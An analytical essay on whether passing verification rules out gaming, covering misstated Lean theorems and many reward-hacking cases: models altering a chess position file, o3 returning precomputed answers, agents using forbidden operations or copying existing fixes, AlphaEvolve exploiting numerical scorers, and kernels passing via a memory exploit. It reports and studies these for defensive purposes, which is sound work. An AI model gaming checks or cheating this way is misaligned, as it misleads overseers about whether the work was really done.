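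A Lean proof has to spell out every step, and each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and Lean rejects the proof if any of them fails. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) emphasise that only this kernel has to be trusted. The proof can come from a careful mathematician or an AI that makes things up, since the kernel applies the same rules to both.

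The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that affected soundness. A second checker gives some protection because it is unlikely to have the same bug. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding OpenAI's Lean proof of the exponent and running it through two checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, both of which accepted it.

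Mathematicians can accept a proof without anybody understanding it. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a post on Henry Yuen's website, discusses another of OpenAI's results. In it, the researcher whose earlier work the result extends presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but needs time to digest it. Mathematicians care a great deal about understanding, so a correct proof that nobody understands gives them less than they would like, but it still settles whether the theorem is true.

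More precisely, it settles whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to compare that statement with the theorem they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is

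$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n .$$

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

OpenAI's exponent theorem has a much smaller mismatch. Maier points out that the manuscript allows algorithms to divide, whereas the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This hardly matters, because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. Still, a reader has to compare the two statements to know this, because no proof checker does.

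### Erdős problem 124

A problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows what can happen when the formal statement is easier than the intended one. Choose some whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all different and at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1 .$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of different powers of these bases.

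The answer depends heavily on whether $d^0 = 1$ counts as a power. In 1996 Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li conjectured that the answer is yes even without the 1s, or without all powers below some chosen exponent, provided the bases have no common factor. Erdős posed the question again in two 1997 papers without that condition, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow 1.

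In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system. The statement, which allowed 1, came from Formal Conjectures, DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. Early announcements said that AI had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years.

Mathematicians quickly noticed that the version with 1s is much easier. Terence Tao pointed out that it follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. The available numbers are listed in increasing order, including a 1 for each base. If no number on the list is more than 1 greater than the sum of those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list.

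To see that the condition holds, let $x$ be the next number on the list. For each base $d$, let $d^m$ be the smallest power not yet listed, so that $d^m \ge x$. The powers of $d$ already on the list add up to

$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m-1}{d-1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d-1} .$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least $x-1$, as Brown's criterion requires, because the fractions $1/(d_i-1)$ add up to at least 1.

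Without the 1s, the argument fails. For 3, 4 and 7, it guarantees only that the earlier numbers add up to $x-4$, which is not enough. For example, 581 = 343 + 81 + 64 + 49 + 27 + 16 + 1, but no sum of different powers of 3, 4 and 7 gives 581 if 1 is excluded.

The Lean statement also contained a typing error. It required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, although the problem says at least 1. Alexeev noticed the error, corrected it and supplied a proof of the corrected version, but the harder conjecture from 1996 was still unproved.

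### The October manuscripts

This kind of comparison became a much bigger job on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs came with Lean versions and more would follow. By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers had some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

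OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues also count 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

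Proof checkers are good at finding sign errors, so the withdrawals are a fair illustration of Lean's value. But they don't show whether the Lean statements in the other papers match the theorems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. In November, a Xena post reported that many of the papers still had not been through the necessary tests, but added that there is no particular reason to expect them to fail.

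Some of the mismatches are easy to find. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the same paper, which is impressive but is not the whole conjecture. OpenAI, which supplied the code to accompany the paper, never claimed that it proved more, but a reader who sees "Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it does.

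Other mismatches would be hard to spot because the statements are so long. Xena cites a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom had produced a machine-checked proof of it. Understanding the statement alone means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Xena argues that the strongest evidence for the definitions being right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

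This is a reasonable argument, because most random mistakes in a definition would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. Failure to find a proof would expose the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the misstated version of Erdős problem 124, which was easier to prove than the original.

When a system searches through many problems, misstated ones can make up a larger share of its successes than of the original collection. Suppose a collection has 1,000 formal statements of open problems, of which 20 are accidentally easy because they are misstated. A system that proves 90% of those and 3% of the rest will return about 18 proofs of misstated problems and 29 proofs of real ones, so nearly two in five of its successes will be for misstated problems. (These numbers are invented and do not describe OpenAI's release.) This happens even if the system is not looking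 for mistakes, because it succeeds more often where a mistake makes the problem easier, just as a search for antennas tends to favour designs that the simulator overrates.

Better libraries would reduce the number of statements people have to check from scratch. According to Xena, Mathlib's definitions are trustworthy because human experts have checked them carefully. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about calls to put everything into Lean as fast as possible, and warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

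### Is proving a misstated theorem gaming?

In problem 124, the measured proxy was a proof that Lean accepts. If the intended outcome was a proof of the 1996 conjecture, Aristotle satisfied the proxy without achieving that outcome, so its proof is an exploit under the divergence test.

The test concerns what a solution achieved, regardless of who was to blame, so it doesn't matter that people wrote the statement Aristotle proved. The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick also did what its reward specified, and its designers had measured the height from the wrong point. If a faulty specification were an excuse, hardly any exploit would count as gaming.

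A better defence is that the intended outcome was a proof of the statement Aristotle received. On this view, the proof is a success, and the error was announcing it as the solution to a harder problem. The defence is unusually strong here because the easy version is a plausible reading of what Erdős published in 1997. Anyone who wanted the answer to that version now has it, and can check the proof in a few lines.

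The defence would be much weaker for the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A system that set every number to 0 would correctly disprove that version, but nobody wanted to know whether it was true. The result would be interesting only if someone claimed it disproved the actual theorem, and that claim would be false.

Erdős problem 124 is harder to classify because people wanted different things from the proof. It was a success for anyone testing whether Aristotle could prove a given Lean statement without help, but an exploit for anyone who wanted the 1996 conjecture settled. Lean checked the proof correctly, but that check could not establish whether the proved statement was the one people meant to ask about.

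## Does a verified outcome rule out gaming?

Everyone agreed that Aristotle had proved the statement in its Lean file, yet people disagreed about whether it had solved the problem. Other checks seem to leave less room for dispute. Running every case cleared Babak Hodjat's multiplexer program, and expanding the algebra clears a scheme for multiplying matrices. Verdicts like these rest on a short argument:

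1. A solution is gaming only if it satisfies the proxy without reaching the intended outcome.
2. A solution that passes verification has reached the intended outcome.
3. Therefore, a solution that passes verification is not gaming.

A convenient name for this is the sufficiency argument, since it makes a verified outcome sufficient to clear a solution. Let $V(x)$ mean that solution $x$ passes verification, $O(x)$ that it reaches the intended outcome, $P(x)$ that it satisfies the proxy and $G(x)$ that it is gaming. Then

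$$G(x) \Rightarrow P(x) \wedge \neg O(x), \qquad V(x) \Rightarrow O(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(x) \Rightarrow \neg G(x).$$

The argument is valid. If a solution passes verification, it reached the intended outcome (premise 2). If it were also gaming, it did not reach that outcome (premise 1), which is a contradiction. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

$P(x)$ does not appear in the proof, so the score does not affect the conclusion. Refuting premise 1 requires a solution that reached the intended outcome and still counts as gaming.

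### Forcing a disabled gripper

A robot arm described by Lehman and colleagues is a good candidate. A team that included Ecarlat used an evolutionary search to collect ways for the arm to move a small box around a table to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and launch it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, the team disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily.

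The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the gripper closer and swept it quickly across the table into the box. The collision forced the fingers open, and they gripped the box firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

If the intended outcome was for the box to be moved to many places, a camera above the table could verify it, and by the sufficiency argument the arm's solution would not count as gaming. But the team had deliberately removed the arm's ability to grasp. Lehman and colleagues write that the search undermined the experimenters' intent, and they list the case with exploited bugs instead of valid solutions.

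A similar trick in another experiment broke no rule. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to guide a simulated arm to a target in midair, and the search took five times as long as before. A bug in the new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. It reached them by slowly turning its elbow away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. Both arms compensated for a missing part with a sudden movement. But nobody had meant to disable this arm's motor, and inspecting the arm or the target would not reveal that.

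Whether the gripper case counts against premise 1 depends on why the team disabled the gripper. If they wanted to know what a damaged robot can still do, the forced grasp was an excellent answer. If they wanted a collection of pushing movements, they did not get one, and the grasp was an ordinary exploit. The case counts against premise 1 only if they wanted the box moved and separately ruled out grasping it. Lehman and colleagues do not say which reason the team had.

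A more recent case involved a written rule. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions a programming task called Restricted MLM. The instructions allow only a small subset of the operations in Torch, a machine-learning library. AI agents often used forbidden operations, which the scorer did not reliably catch, and many of them scored very highly. A program that breaks this rule may still do its job well, so testing its performance would not reveal the violation.

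### Did anybody win at chess?

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported experiments in which language models had to beat a strong chess engine. The models could run commands on the computer hosting the game. Some altered the file that stored the position, giving themselves an overwhelming advantage, and the engine resigned. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this a toy setting, but it is a useful comparison with the gripper.

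This case is an ordinary exploit, so it is not a counterexample to premise 1. The model was told to win, and it did get the engine to resign, though by a method nobody wanted. But a resignation wins a game of chess only if the players started from the standard position and made legal moves. The model changed a file, which is not a move, so the computer recorded a win that was not a win at chess.

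Philosophers call rules like these constitutive because they create the thing they govern. Checkmate would not exist without the rules of chess, but a box can be on the left side of a table whether or not anyone has a rule about grasping. A photograph can therefore verify where the box is, but to verify a win at chess, someone has to replay the game from the beginning and check that each move was legal.

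The verdict would change if the task were to defeat the computer by any available means, because altering a file to make the engine resign could then be what the organisers wanted. METR similarly suggests that models might treat some of its tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This is most plausible for cybersecurity tasks, which already require hacking.

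A different kind of cheating would be harder to classify. Suppose a model started a second copy of the chess engine, used it to choose every move, and won. The moves would all be legal and the win would be real, but the model would not have worked out any of the moves itself.

### Copied homework

This resembles copying homework, which Krakovna and colleagues give as a plain example of gaming. A teacher could check every answer against the textbook and find no mistakes, so by the sufficiency argument the student who copied seems not to have gamed the assignment.

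The argument fails here because it uses "outcome" in two senses. In premise 1, the intended outcome is that the student learns the material, but the teacher checks only that the answers are right. If both premises refer to learning, then marking the worksheet does not verify the outcome, and the conclusion no longer follows. Copied homework therefore shows that people can carefully verify the wrong thing, but it is not a counterexample to premise 1.

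Dharna and colleagues report the same mistake in experiments that trained agents to control armies in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought training was on track. Then they looked at what the agents were doing and found that they had learned to run outside the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. This handed their armies back to the game's own, fairly competent computer player, which won the battles.

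Programming tasks are a less clear-cut case. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines tasks built from public software projects. The designers restore a project to its state before a bug fix, then give an AI agent a description of the bug. Hidden tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, determine the reward. Some agents find the original fix in the environment instead of working one out from the code, and the paper counts this as reward hacking.

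However, the paper also describes the real objective as a correct fix for the fault, and the recovered fix may be the one the project's maintainers accepted. A maintainer who wants working software would welcome the existing fix. Copying it is an exploit only if the purpose is to train or measure an agent's ability to find fixes itself, which is presumably why people build such environments.

Copying can also produce a result that is useless to everyone. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned it, so the output was right even though the program hadn't done the calculation itself.

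One way to distinguish these cases is to remove the source the solution was copied from and check whether the solution still works. A student who copied will struggle with new problems in a classroom, and o3's shortcut has nothing to return if the answer hasn't already been calculated. But the recovered software fix keeps working after the original is gone. It falls short only if the person wanted an agent that can also fix the next fault.

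### Approval after the fact

Premise 1 also assumes that designers have an intended outcome before there is a solution. But they often discover what they will accept only when they see what a search returns. If their approval creates the intention, then "it reached the intended outcome" means little more than "they liked it", and any solution they like passes.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and used evolution to set the connections between them. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a classic design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards a light. Many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead, and some approached it backwards.

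Watson and Ficici later found that spinning still worked at speeds too high for the classic robot to correct its course in time, and that it coped better with small differences between robots. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners. Lehman and colleagues list spinning among the valid solutions.

This approval did not change the task. The robots were supposed to reach the light, and they did. That already made their behavior a solution, and the analysis showed how good it was. Similarly, the team whose robot walked on its elbows had asked for a gait that kept the feet off the ground before anyone believed one existed.

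Designers can also reject a solution after seeing it. Dharna and colleagues describe a project to control a tokamak, a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to confine extremely hot gas called plasma. A controller trained by reinforcement learning held the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had doubted it was possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again. The team made those coils unavailable and trained a new controller that worked without them.

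The physicists wanted to avoid breaking their tokamak before they saw the result, but they hadn't said so or forbidden this use of the coils. Martin Riedmiller, who led the work, says a human designer would never have used the coils this way, because the mechanical problem was well known.

A useful question is therefore whether the designers would have accepted the solution if someone had described it to them before the search began. The physicists would have rejected theirs, but Watson and Ficici would probably have accepted theirs if they wanted robots that reach the light. People may not answer reliably afterwards, especially if the surprising result would make a good paper. Writing down the intended outcome beforehand helps because it makes any later change visible. For instance, when NASA changed its satellites' orbit, it issued new antenna requirements, so nobody had to treat them as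 the original ones.

Permission given in advance avoids this difficulty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes several instructions that researchers can add to the same programming task. In one, they tell the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script and that the task description is just a guide. In another, they ask it to hack whenever it can, to help find weaknesses in the training environment. In a third, they forbid hacking. The same shortcut would be a success under either of the first two instructions and an exploit under the third, but in each case the researchers have stated their intention before the model acts.

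Users' approval is not evidence that a solution works if the solution produced that approval. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give them useful directions, or it could nudge them into choosing destinations that are easier to reach. Either way, the users end up where they want to be. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing where users end up with where they wanted to go before the system influenced them.

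### Widening the outcome

The tokamak and the forced gripper remain awkward for the sufficiency argument. Its defender can reply that the broken constraint was part of the intended outcome. On this view, the physicists wanted a stable plasma in an undamaged machine, and Ecarlat's team wanted a box that moved without being grasped. Neither solution delivered that, so premise 1 is safe. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the constraints, the full outcome is

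$$O^*(x) = O(x) \wedge C_1(x) \wedge C_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge C_n(x).$$

This reply is often natural. Hardly anyone who asks for a stable plasma would be pleased to get one at the price of the tokamak. The trouble is that nobody knows where the list ends. Lehman and colleagues observe that fitness functions often leave out what experts know implicitly, because some solutions seem too ridiculous to need excluding. Suppose a task has 50 constraints and the designer has a 98% chance of remembering each one, independently of the others. The chance of a complete list is only $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. (The numbers are invented, and a forgotten constraint matters only if a solution breaks it.)

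Verification also becomes harder, because it must now establish every item on the list. A photograph of the box is no longer enough, since someone has to know how the box got there. The reply defends premise 1 by making premise 2 much harder to satisfy.

The same problem arises in research on reward functions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that adding constraints to reinforcement learning can prevent misbehaviour, but that choosing the constraints and their weights then replaces designing a reward as the difficult part. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use rewards that can depend on an agent's actions as well as on the state of the world, so the true reward in their theory could penalise grasping. But they argue that a reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for people's broad values, will always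 leave room for hacking. If so, the list of constraints is complete only when it covers nearly everything people care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues add that encoding all of these values may be intractable, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from their results.

Putting the constraint in the instructions is not enough either. METR tried adding sentences to the prompt for a task that o3 tended to hack, and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the results. The model hacked in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt and in 19 (95%) when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the request helped. Even if newer models respond differently, someone would still need to check that they followed the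 constraint.

### Keeping the rule separate

The defender can instead leave the definition of the outcome unchanged and treat a broken constraint as a different kind of violation. Someone who drives through red lights to reach a hospital still gets there, but also breaks the law. Similarly, the arm moved the box but broke the experimenters' rule against grasping. On this view, it did not game the task, so the sufficiency argument needs no revision.

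A solution that isn't gaming can therefore still be unacceptable. The tokamak controller really did stabilise the plasma, but nobody should run it again. Verifying the outcome doesn't show whether a solution is fit to use, which is a separate question.

Some benchmarks check for cheating separately from checking the outcome. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. A separate program scores the finished work on cases the agents have not seen. The researchers also examined what the agents did along the way, and gave a score of zero whenever a model had intentionally cheated and the exploit was in the submitted work. This removed credit that the scoring program had given to eight of the 2,912 attempts.

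Keeping the rule separate is usually the better reply because it makes clear what a check has established. People can finish verifying that the plasma was stable for two seconds, but not that nothing else was wrong. Chess is an exception because its rules determine what a win is, so they belong in the outcome. With either reply, someone still has to think of the constraints and check them before using the solution.

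### Other definitions

Some researchers would reject premise 1 outright. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that an action has gamed the specification if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. They do not require it to miss the intended outcome. One of their tests shows what this adds. A language model acts as a customer service agent and has to share a link with which customers can rate it. The researchers measure whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones:

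$$\max(0,\; p_{\text{angry}} - p_{\text{friendly}}),$$

where each $p$ is the share of conversations without the link. The model could solve every customer's problem and still game its rating. Someone who applied the divergence test would first have to say whether the intended outcome was good service or an honest rating.

Dharna and colleagues are just as explicit, devoting a group of anecdotes to cases where the objective may correctly describe what the designers want, but a weakness in the environment lets an agent achieve it by unintended means.

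Skalse and colleagues define something else. For them, "hackable" describes a pair of reward functions, not a solution. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the average total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

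A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1, while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable. Yet a robot that cleans all three rooms also gets the top proxy score, and the owner gets a clean house. Checking that the house is clean shows that this robot did the job, but it doesn't show that the proxy is unhackable, since a later robot could get the same score by cleaning only the attic.

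Laidlaw and colleagues do judge policies, by comparing them with a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. They start with a proxy $\tilde{R}$ that is positively correlated with the true reward $R$ when agents behave ordinarily. Reward hacking occurs if a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde{R}$ does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise it made the self-driving cars block the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, based on total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

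*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Oddly, under this definition, a language model that would have lost every chess game against the engine anyway does not hack the reward by altering the file, because doing so cannot reduce its number of real wins. Whether copying homework counts as hacking also depends on the comparison, since a student who copies learns less than one who does the exercises but no less than one who ignores them.

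METR uses "reward hacking" for any way a model cheats on a task, so the label depends partly on what the model knew or was trying to do. When asked ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time. METR left Restricted MLM out of one of its counts because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had forgotten it. Yet it did count agents that tried to read the answers to a programming contest from a place that didn't contain them. Under the divergence test, those attempts were just failures, because they could not satisfy any proxy.

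Applied to the main cases, the definitions give different verdicts.

| Definition of gaming or hacking | Forced gripper | Altered chess file | Recovered software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the proxy but misses the outcome | No, if the outcome is where the box goes | Yes | No, if the outcome is a repaired program |
| Unintended and scores highly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does worse than the base policy on the true reward | No, if only the box's position counts | No, if the model would have lost anyway | No, if only the repair counts |
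| Cheating | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Premise 1 is true under the definition in the top row and false under the one below it, so the dispute is partly about what a word means. But the definition also affects any figure for how often models hack, since the forced gripper counts under one definition and not under another. *EvalSafetyGap* sensibly recommends that anyone reporting such figures state the rule they used to decide what counts as an exploit.

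Krakovna and colleagues' definition has the advantage that people can apply it without knowing what happened inside the system. It also makes the sufficiency argument depend entirely on premise 2, that a solution which passes verification has reached the intended outcome. A check can cover the wrong outcome, as in the copied homework example. Even when it covers the right one, a solution may interfere with the check or work only under test conditions. For some outcomes, nobody yet has a check that could establish whether a solution reached them.

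## Solutions that exploit the check itself

A verifier's verdict is another measurement, so a solution can satisfy it without doing the job, just as it can with the original score. This puts the second premise of the sufficiency argument in doubt, because passing verification guarantees the intended outcome only if the verifier never passes a solution that failed.

Mathematics is a good place to look for mistakes in checking programs because the intended outcome is exact. If a wrong answer passes, the program that checked it must be faulty.

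### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve also found the 48-multiplication scheme for matrices. For these problems, it usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time to search, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. The team had to supply a scoring program for every problem.

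AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems. It improved on earlier work, at least in some special case, on a little over 20. It fell well short on several, and the team reported those too.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
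| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s whose running sums over the multiples of any number stay between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two, often in fields where they were not experts. Working this fast also means writing many scoring programs quickly, and some of theirs had loopholes.

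### Scores that were too good

The very first problem they tried went wrong. It asks for a function $f$ that makes

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that misled the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

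A simpler function shows the weakness. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from the curve's height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $\cos^2(100\pi x)$ has height 1 at every one of those points, so the program estimates an area of 1, but the real area is 1/2.

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and fixed step widths. A program can integrate these exactly, so there are no gaps between sample points to exploit. The same restriction had worked on four similar problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

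A second loophole appeared in a problem about networks. A network's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are connected by a line, and its triangle density is the share of triples of points in which all three pairs are connected. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density of a large network for each edge density. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

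AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and each gave one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines, measured the area underneath, and gave smaller areas better scores. AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for real networks.

The cause was the straight lines, which led the program to give credit for networks that could not exist. The lowest possible triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. A straight line between these points passes through 0.111 at an edge density of 7/12, but Razborov's formula gives 0.119 there, because the true curve bulges upwards. All 100 of AlphaEvolve's networks were real, but it had spaced them so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

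The team repaired the scoring with a rule that holds for every network. If $C(\rho)$ is the lowest triangle density at edge density $\rho$, then for any higher density $\rho'$,

$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho).$$

For an edge density of 7/12, the program can now conclude only that the answer is at most 0.222 from the network at 2/3, and at most $0 + 3 \times 1/12 = 0.25$ from the network at 1/2. It uses the lower figure, 0.222. This is above the true value, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by supplying a real network with an edge density closer to 7/12. With the new scoring, AlphaEvolve's results converged on Razborov's curve.

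The new rule is still an approximation, but its errors can only lower a candidate's score. A scorer like this may undervalue a good solution, but a search cannot exploit its errors to get a bad solution overvalued.

The third loophole was in a guessing game, where AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that had access to the function. The team had told the model never to reveal the function, but the programs came to ask questions in a way that sometimes made the model give it away. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, the model might begin its answer by stating the formula, such as 1/(x+6). The team closed the loophole by restricting the model to "yes" and "no", although it still often gave wrong answers.

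In the first two cases, a proven limit exposed the fault. An open problem may have no known limit close enough to reveal the fault, so the same exploit could be mistaken for a discovery.

Sometimes an unexpected score was correct. For an inequality about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true, and asked AlphaEvolve to rule out all the others. It could not rule out a small extra region. The team looked at the polynomials AlphaEvolve had found and realised that they had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. They conjectured two new inequalities as a result, and another mathematician later proved both.

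### Exact arithmetic and stricter scoring

Rounding is another weakness of scoring programs. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, so a typical program that adds 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracts $10^{16}$ gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get with exact fractions and whole numbers. For a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast but "leaky" verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions from the start.

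Exact arithmetic does not help if the program looks in too few places. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, and a program can test this only at a limited number of points. Take

$$f(x) = (x - 0.503)^2 - 0.000004 .$$

A function can be positive at every multiple of 0.01 but negative between 0.501 and 0.505. A test that checks only those multiples would miss the negative values. Georgiev and colleagues list this kind of test among the loopholes AlphaEvolve found.

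The team closed some loopholes in advance. One problem is to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders could have passed the check because of numerical errors, so the program accepted only contacts inside a cube of side 100. Another problem involves counting how often points lie exactly on lines, which can't be determined with rounded numbers. The team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the count exact but excluded some valid arrangements.

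In a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, AlphaEvolve was asked to find the largest object that can get round two corners in a corridor. The team divided space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. They estimate the resulting sofa's volume at 1.84 but claim only 1.81 as proven. They estimate that the larger of the two earlier designs has a volume of about 1.77.

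Google Cloud gives its customers similar advice in *Reward hacking prevention*, which warns that AlphaEvolve may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores, through rounding or leaked test data. It recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model and confirming that the program has changed only the code it was allowed to. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably stored the answer in advance. Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make every run use the same "random" numbers. This stops a program from scoring well by luck, but it also gives the search a fixed set of cases to fit. The last recommendation, testing the winners on fresh data after the experiment, addresses that problem.

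### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote machine-learning code to run faster on graphics processors. It used language models and an evolutionary search to turn code from PyTorch, a widely used library, into kernels, which are small programs written for the processor itself. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals.

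Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the gains. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company thanked a reader for finding the problem and apologised for the oversight. The page *AI CUDA Engineer* gives more of its statement.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug in KernelBench, a popular set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. To check a kernel, the program first ran the original code, which wrote the right answer into the processor's memory. It then ran the new kernel, which could receive the same piece of memory for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. It also ran fast because it skipped most of the work. The fix was to run the new kernel first, before the right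 answer was in memory.

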